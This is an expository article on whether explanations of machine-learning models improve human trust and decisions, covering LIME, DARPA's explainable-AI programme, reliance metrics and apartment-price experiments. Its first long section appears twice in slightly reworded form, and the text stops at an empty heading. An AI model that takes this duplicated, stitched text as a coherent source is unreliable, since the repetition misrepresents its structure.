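# Do explanations improve people's trust in machine-learning models, and when does extra information make decisions worse?

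## What studies of explanations and trust measure

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help people make decisions. A model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to a new one. It might recommend refusing a loan, for example, and a loan officer decides whether to follow the recommendation. The most accurate models tend to be the hardest to interpret, because they contain so many numerical settings that nobody can find a reason for the output by inspecting them. This leaves the loan officer with little basis for judging the recommendation. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to supply the missing reasons, and an explanation interface is the part of a system that shows them to the user. Researchers hope that people who can see reasons will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many experiments have tested this, but whether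 their results seem to support it depends a good deal on what the researchers measured.

There are four common kinds of explanation interface. One is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that counted for or against the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a model that predicts flu. The screen marks the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

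An example-based explanation shows similar cases beside the new one. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, Turek (2021) describes a version for chest X-rays. The radiologist sees the patient's image next to images that the model classes as showing a collapsed lung and images that it classes as clear.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, a refused applicant might read that the model would have approved the application if they had less debt. A written explanation gives the reasons in sentences. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) includes one that justifies the label "downy woodpecker" by citing the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

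### Where the expectation came from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and made the best-known argument that explanations help people decide what to trust. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data they held back from training, but those data often share the training data's flaws, so a model can score well for bad reasons. If people can see which features drove a prediction, they can use their knowledge of the subject, which the test score leaves out, to notice when the model relies on something irrelevant. The paper argues that this should help people decide both whether to act on a single prediction and whether to put the model into use at all.

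LIME treats the model as a sealed box and experiments on it. To explain how a model classified one document, it makes thousands of altered copies with random words deleted, runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum of word presences to those outputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

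L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, π measures closeness to the original case, L is how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty amounts to a cap on the number of words. Since the copies are a random sample, the weights are estimates. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the sources of that uncertainty and warned that the trustworthiness of an explanation is itself not obvious.

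Two of the paper's experiments with people concern trust. In one, crowd workers compared two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first was trained on raw newsgroup posts and relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". It scored 94.0% on posts held back from training but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. The second was trained on cleaned posts and scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests. Anyone choosing by the score on held-back posts, the usual test, would have picked the worse classifier. Workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at picking the better one.

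In the other, more famous experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students said they trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw the image regions LIME highlighted, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

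The founding result is a justified fall in trust, but it offers only weak support for what people later hoped explanations would do. The same students answered twice, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. The test also didn't include a sound classifier, so a general loss of trust in classifiers would have produced the same numbers. Both experiments concern the choice of a model. For decisions about whether to act on a single prediction, such as a doctor's decision about a patient, the paper relied on simulated users, which were programs that discounted a preset list of untrustworthy features by a fixed rule. It did not test whether real people could do the same.

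DARPA studied the question on a much larger scale in its explainable AI programme, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme aimed to produce AI systems that end users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Typical end users were intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's many alerts to pursue, or operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

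The programme sorted the effects of an explanation under five headings:

- user satisfaction, meaning ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is
- the user's mental model, for instance whether the user can predict what the system will do next
- task performance
- trust assessment, meaning whether the user's trust and future use are appropriate
- correctability, meaning whether the user can find and fix errors, which the programme treated as extra credit

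An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Turek reports that radiologists who used the X-ray examples were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned something about the model, which is different from diagnosing the patient correctly.

Turek's slides also list who needs explanations and when. Developers need them while designing and debugging a system, in enough detail to change it. Testers need them before the system is accepted for use. Operators need help with the decision in front of them. Reviewers, such as commanders and regulators, need to see afterwards that the decisions were defensible and within policy. The husky experiment fits developers or testers, who can spend an hour on a handful of cases. It is weak evidence about operators with a queue of cases to clear, and most experiments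 on following advice put participants in the operator's position.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the mental effort of interpreting them could hinder people. The slides give no effect sizes, but the difference between what people preferred and what helped them suggests that satisfaction ratings may not show whether explanations improve performance.

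### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Reliance is what a person does with the model's advice, and researchers measure it by observing whether the person follows that advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance concerns acting on that party's advice.

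Trust and reliance often go together, but they don't have to. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, and name time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence as other influences on behaviour.

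Questionnaire scores are only loosely connected to how people act on an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations switched to right advice more often than people who did not, yet average trust was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. Spillner and colleagues also found a weak link in a 2026 experiment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis go further and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Questionnaires are good evidence of how people feel, but studies need to record people's decisions to support claims about them.

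Designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than high trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, both overall and on the kind of case at hand. Matching it to the kind of case is harder. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones. A user who knows only its overall accuracy cannot tell when to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues add that the model's errors must have a pattern. If a model fails at random, nobody can spot its failures, so explanations cannot improve case-by-case judgement, and the best policy is to follow whichever of the two, person or model, is right more often.

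### Four outcomes

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | correct acceptance | under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | over-reliance | correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of a model's wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects. Neither rate depends directly on how often the model is right, because the first counts only wrong recommendations and the second only right ones.

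Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice:

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 percentage points, while someone who accepts all advice or decides by coin toss scores zero.

The original papers don't use terms consistently. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a larger share of a model's recommendations than the model gets right. By that standard, a person who accepts seven out of ten recommendations from a model that gets seven of the ten right relies on it to the right degree. But they also show that the same level of reliance can lead to very different accuracy. On a yes/no task, every final decision is correct if the person accepts the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones.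 If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, accuracy is 40%.

Many tasks ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and there people rarely accept or reject advice outright. They move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Here u1 is the person's first estimate, m is the model's estimate and u2 is the person's final estimate. If someone guesses that a repair will take 40 hours, sees a model's estimate of 60 and settles on 45, the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 usually means they adopted it in full.

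Weight of advice is undefined when the first guess already equals the model's. Because it uses absolute values, moving from 40 to 35, away from the advice, also scores 0.25. Campagner et al. (2026) describe a related ratio that avoids this second problem by dividing the distance between the advice and the final decision by the distance between the advice and the initial decision. A larger limitation of both ratios is that they leave out the correct answer, even though a high weight of advice is good only if the model was right.

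### Schemmer and colleagues' two measures

Counting acceptances also doesn't show whether a person followed the model or already knew the answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person record a decision before seeing the advice, then let them revise it. They exclude every case in which the first decision matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same, on the ground that prior agreement is not evidence of reliance.

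From the disagreements they compute two numbers. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right advice / all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

Relative self-reliance covers the opposite situation:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their right answer / all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

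Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would accept every correction they needed and reject every bad one. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a theoretical ideal, because people have no basis for recognizing random errors.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and the other half also saw words highlighted using LIME. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with the verdict alone and 38.9% with the highlights. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% and 69.5%, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They interpret this as an improvement in people's use of correct advice, because indiscriminate acceptance would have significantly lowered self-reliance. That interpretation is reasonable, but I would not rely on it, because the gain is right at the conventional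 threshold for significance (p = 0.05) and, with standard errors of about three points, the experiment could have missed a small loss of self-reliance.

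## What studies of explanations and trust measure

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help make decisions. A model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to a new one. It might recommend refusing a loan, for example, and a loan officer then decides whether to follow the recommendation. The most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand. They contain so many numerical settings that nobody can find a reason for the recommendation by inspecting them, so the loan officer has little basis for judging it. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to supply the missing reasons, and the part of a system that shows them to people is called an explanation interface. Researchers hope that people who can see reasons will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many experiments have tested this, and whether their results seem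 to support it depends a good deal on what the researchers chose to measure.

One of the four common kinds of explanation interface is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that counted for or against the prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu. The screen marks the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

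An example-based explanation shows similar cases beside the new one. Turek (2021) describes a version for chest X-rays in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The radiologist sees the patient's image next to example images with and without a collapsed lung.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model's output to change. For example, a refused applicant might read that the model would have approved the same application with less existing debt. A written explanation gives the reasons in sentences. An example in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) explains the label "downy woodpecker" by citing the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

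### Where the expectation came from

The flu example comes from the paper that introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The paper also made a much-repeated argument that explanations help people decide what to trust. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data they held back from training, but those data often share the flaws of the training data, so a model can score well for bad reasons. People know things about the subject that the test score doesn't reflect. If they can see which features drove a prediction, they can notice that the model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two decisions that this should help with: whether to act on a single prediction, and whether to deploy the model at all.

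LIME treats the model as a sealed box and experiments on it. To explain how a model classified one document, it makes thousands of altered copies with random words deleted, runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum of word presences to those outputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

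L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, π measures closeness to the original case, L is how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty amounts to a cap on the number of words. Since the copies are a random sample, the weights are estimates. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the sources of that uncertainty and warned that the trustworthiness of an explanation is itself not obvious.

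Two of the LIME paper's experiments with people bear directly on trust. In one, crowd workers compared two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "atheism". One classifier, trained on raw newsgroup posts, relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". It scored 94.0% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on a fresh collection of web pages. The other, trained on cleaned posts, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. Workers who saw side-by-side explanations of both were good at picking the better one.

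In the other experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw the image regions LIME highlighted, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

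In the founding result, explanations lowered trust in a classifier that deserved less of it, but this is weak evidence for what people later hoped explanations would do. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The test also didn't include a sound classifier, so the numbers would have been the same if the students had come to distrust all classifiers. In both experiments, people judged a whole model. For the doctor's problem of whether to act on a particular prediction for a particular patient, the paper relied on simulated users, which were programs that discounted a preset list of untrustworthy features by a fixed rule. That left open whether real people could do the same.

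DARPA studied the question on a much larger scale in its explainable AI programme, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme's aim was AI systems that end users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). A typical end user was an intelligence analyst who had to decide which of a system's many alerts to pursue. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

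The programme sorted the effects of an explanation under five headings:

- user satisfaction, meaning ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is
- the user's mental model, for instance whether the user can predict what the system will do next
- task performance
- trust assessment, meaning whether the user's trust and future use are appropriate
- correctability, meaning whether the user can find and fix errors, which the programme treated as extra credit

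An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Turek reports that radiologists in the X-ray study were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned something about the model, but that is different from diagnosing the patient correctly.

Turek's slides also list who needs explanations and when. Developers need them while designing and debugging a system, in enough detail to change it. Testers need them before anyone accepts the system for use. Operators need help with the decision in front of them. Reviewers, including commanders and regulators, need to see afterwards that the decisions were defensible and within policy. The husky experiment resembles the work of a developer or tester, who can spend an hour on a few cases. It is weak evidence about operators with many cases to get through, and most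 experiments on following advice simulate the operator's position.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the mental effort of interpreting them could hinder users. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings. Even so, the difference between what users preferred and what helped them is a reason to be cautious about satisfaction ratings.

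### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Reliance is what a person does with the model's advice, and researchers measure it by observing whether the person follows it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which concerns acting on that party's advice.

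Trust and reliance often go together, but they don't have to. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) name time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence as other influences on behaviour, and treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

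Questionnaire scores are only loosely related to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Spillner and colleagues also found a weak link in a 2026 experiment. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations switched to right advice more often than people who did not, yet average trust was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Questionnaires are good evidence of how people feel, but a study has to record people's decisions to support claims about them.

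Designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than high trust. Calibrated trust matches how often the model is right, both overall and on the kind of case at hand. Matching it case by case is harder. If a model is right on 95% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, for example, a user who knows only its overall accuracy cannot tell when to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues add that for case-by-case judgement to be possible, the model's errors must have a pattern. If a model fails at random, nobody can spot its failures, so explanations cannot improve that judgement, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model.

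### Four outcomes

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | correct acceptance | under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | over-reliance | correct rejection |

As a rate, over-reliance is the number of wrong recommendations the person accepts divided by the number of wrong recommendations. Under-reliance is the number of right recommendations the person rejects divided by the number of right ones. Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice:

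discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Someone who accepts all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 percentage points. Accepting all the advice gives a score of zero, and deciding by coin toss gives zero on average.

Terms vary from paper to paper. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of a model's recommendations than the model gets right. By that standard, a person who accepts seven out of ten recommendations from a model that is right seven times in ten relies on it to the right degree. But they also show that the same acceptance rate can lead to very different accuracy. On a yes/no task, if the person accepts the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones,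 accuracy is 40%.

Many tasks ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and there people often move only part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Here u1 is the person's first estimate, m is the model's estimate and u2 is the person's final estimate. Suppose someone guesses that a repair will take 40 hours, sees a model's estimate of 60 and changes their guess to 45. They moved 5 hours of the 20-hour gap, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 usually means they adopted the model's.

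Weight of advice is undefined when the first guess equals the model's. Because it uses absolute values, moving from 40 to 35, away from the advice, also scores 0.25. Campagner et al. (2026) present it alongside a related ratio that does distinguish direction, which is the distance between the advice and the final decision divided by the distance between the advice and the initial decision. Neither ratio includes the correct answer, so a high weight of advice is desirable only if the model was right.

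### Schemmer and colleagues' two measures

Counting acceptances also doesn't show whether people followed the model or already knew the answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person record a decision before seeing the advice, then let them revise it. They exclude every case in which the first decision and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise argues that nobody can infer reliance from agreement that existed before the advice.

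From the disagreements they compute two numbers. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right advice / all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

Relative self-reliance covers the opposite situation:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their right answer / all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

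Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would accept every correction they needed and reject every wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal, because people have no basis for recognizing random errors.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and the other half also saw words highlighted using LIME. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with the verdict alone and 38.9% with the highlights. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% with the verdict alone and 69.5% with the highlights, a difference well within chance. The researchers interpret this as a real improvement, because indiscriminate acceptance would have significantly lowered self-reliance. That interpretation is reasonable but not secure, because the gain in AI reliance is right at the conventional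 significance threshold (p = 0.05), and standard errors of about three points leave room for a small loss of self-reliance that the experiment could not detect.

In other research, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature attributions alone. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with explanations that included examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but averaging the two measures would have obscured a gain in one and a loss in the other.

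In the two-step workflow, people may stick with a first answer once they have committed to it. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real settings include no independent first decision, because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The workflow is still the norm in this research, used in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### How accuracy can rise while discrimination falls

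Suppose people face 100 yes/no cases with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 80%. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes/no task gives the right answer, so the number of correct decisions is the number of cases where people accept right advice plus the number where they reject wrong advice.

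| Illustration: model right on 80 of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 76 |
| Discrimination | 25 points | 10 points |

The explanations improve accuracy only because people accept more of all recommendations, right and wrong, from a model that is usually right. Over-reliance rises from 50% to 80%, and people become worse at telling right advice from wrong. They reject 30 recommendations without explanations and 12 with them, and two-thirds of those rejections are mistakes in both cases (20 and eight). A study that reported only accuracy would therefore make the explanations look like a success.

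The same change in behaviour does harm when the model is worse. If the model were right only half the time, accuracy would drop from 62.5% to 55%. The explanations add 15 points on cases with right advice and cost 30 points on cases with wrong advice, so for a model that is right in a share p of cases, the two effects cancel when

15p = 30(1 − p)

which gives p = 2/3. A model that is right more than two times in three makes these explanations look helpful, and a model below that line makes them look harmful, though people behave identically in both cases. Researchers often choose the cases that participants see, and with them the value of p. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate in general, but they picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time.

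Real data can show a milder version of the pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

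*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss from relying on a model badly into two parts. It compares participants' actual score with two others. The first is the best score anyone could reach by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the model's. The second is the best score possible for someone who sides with the model exactly as often as the participants did, but on the ideal cases. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the model too much or too little. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from picking the wrong cases. The two losses may need different remedies. People who misjudge how good the model is might need only its accuracy figures, while people who fail to use the information they are shown might need better incentives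 or a better display.

Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation adds nothing for their ideal decision-maker, who already extracts all the information in both. If explanations help actual people, they must do it by making that information easier to notice or use.

### Comparison groups

A study can attribute an effect to an explanation only if it compares the right groups. The most important are people who decide without advice, people who see the model's recommendation without an explanation (the advice-only condition), people who see both, and the model alone.

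| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Advice only against no advice | Whether the recommendation helps |
| Advice with explanation against advice only | What the explanation adds |
| Advice with explanation against no advice | The joint effect of both, with no way to divide the credit |
| Advice with explanation against model alone | Whether keeping a person involved improves on the model |

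The advice-only condition is the most important one to include in a study of explanations. If people do better with explained advice than with no advice, the whole improvement may come from the recommendation rather than the explanation. Researchers can also compute the model's own score from its recommendations without extra participants, provided they use the same cases. In the illustration with 80 right recommendations, the model alone scores 80, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have beaten both groups, which scored 70 and 76.

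Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone, so a study can show it only by comparing their joint score with both the model's score and the score of people working without advice. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study did not achieve it. With advice and explanations, they got 56.3% of the reviews right, which was not reliably better than the 53.9% they got right without advice.

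DARPA's evaluation plan, as Gunning and Aha describe it, included two further groups. One saw partial explanations, which helps show which parts of an explanation matter. The other used a standard system that could not produce explanations. This second group is needed because building a model to be explainable can change its accuracy, and switching off the new system's explanations would not reveal that change.

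A benefit in any of these comparisons could be training value, use-time value, or both. Training value is the improvement that remains after people have practiced with explanations and no longer have the tool. Use-time value is the improvement from having an explanation on screen while deciding. A study that tests people only while the explanations are visible cannot distinguish the two, because participants may learn from the early cases and apply the lesson to the later ones.

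## Apartment prices and the errors people missed when they could see the model

One series of experiments held a model's predictions constant and changed only how much of the model people could see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They ran four experiments, recruited 3,800 people in all and published the final version in 2021. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. At first they chose not to predict whether seeing the model would make people better or worse at catching its mistakes. Someone who understands a model may be better at spotting its errors, but may also trust it too much.

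### Four displays of the same prediction

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The simpler version used two features:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept those numbers and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

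The four main groups formed a 2×2 design. People used either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, and saw either its prediction alone or its coefficients as well. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, including those the two-feature model ignored.

The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore saw the same apartments and the same advice, so no group could do better because of better advice. The groups with hidden coefficients received only the advice, while the others also saw the coefficients as an explanation.

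Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then worked through twelve more without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The eight-feature model gave a different price, so the researchers could compare the effects of showing and hiding the coefficients, but not the effects of using two features and eight. Apartment 12 was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million. It had no sale price, so the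 researchers measured how far people's estimates were from the model's.

The model made large errors on ordinary apartments too. It priced one three-bedroom apartment $560,000 too low, a larger dollar error than on apartment 11, but nobody could have predicted that error from the apartment's layout. The bathroom error, however, follows a pattern that anyone can work out from the coefficients, and Schemmer and colleagues consider such a pattern necessary for case-by-case judgement. If seeing the coefficients helps people overrule a model, it should help them correct the bathroom error.

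### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants. As the researchers expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these people did not follow the model significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs (p = 0.5). The experiment was designed to detect gaps of $50,000 or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

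People with the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model did (p < 0.001), but their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. A study that measured only confidence would have reported that transparency increased trust. The difference in confidence was small, and it did not reappear in Experiment 2 (p = 0.30).

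On ordinary apartments, all four groups with a model were more accurate than the group without one, but less accurate than the model alone. On apartment 11, people without a model came closest to the sale price, people with a model did worse, and the model alone did worst. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen.

Showing people the model's coefficients kept them closer to its inflated $1.5 million prediction for apartment 12 (p = 0.003). The effect was modest. The paper's statistics imply an average gap of about $37,000 between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't, which is 0.19 standard deviations, or 2.5% of the model's prediction.

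The evidence from apartment 11 is mixed. Estimates in the visible and hidden groups were about equally far from the model's prediction, but the visible groups' estimates were further from the sale price (p < 0.001). Both can be true because estimates equally far from the model's prediction can be above or below it. The comparison with the sale price was not among the preregistered hypotheses.

Experiment 2 repeated the study with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. This time the researchers predicted that people who could see the model would correct it less, and on apartment 12 they did (p < 0.001). The gap was about $6,700, or 0.34 standard deviations, on a prediction of about $150,000.

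### First estimates and a warning

In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guesses of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimates. Experiment 3 removed those guesses. Its 1,000 participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments, before they heard about any model. They then went back to each apartment, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and revised their estimate. Participants who saw the model's coefficients no longer did significantly worse on either apartment 11 (p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (p = 0.85).

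This experiment also measured weight of advice, which again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.21). But those models differed in both the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. Across all four groups, visibility did affect weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the reported statistics imply that people gave visible models more weight. In Experiment 1, people with visible models had stayed slightly further from the predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Visibility seems to have had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model in ordinary cases, though these results don't rule out an effect.

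A fifth group in Experiment 3 saw the same predictions under the label "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as people followed the model.

Experiment 4 tested whether people were overlooking the odd layout. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with visible or hidden coefficients, and none had to guess its predictions. On the two unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. One of these apartments was apartment 12 from the earlier experiments. The other also had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million.

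Without the message, people who could see the model's coefficients again stayed closer to its inflated prices than people who couldn't, for both apartments (p < 0.001 for each). The message moved estimates away from those prices (p < 0.001 for each). Among people who saw the message, estimates no longer differed significantly between those who could see the coefficients and those who couldn't, for either the larger apartment (p = 0.996) or the smaller one (p = 0.10).

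The table shows the results for apartment 12 on a common scale, calculated from the reported test statistics. A positive number means that people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated prediction.

| Experiment | On screen at the final estimate | Visible–hidden gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | their guess of the model's prediction | 0.19 |
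| 2 (750 people) | their guess of the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| 3 (1,000 people) | their own first estimate | 0.01 |
| 4, no message (397 people) | neither | 0.37 |
| 4, with message (403 people) | neither, but a warning about the layout | 0.00 |

### Was it information overload?

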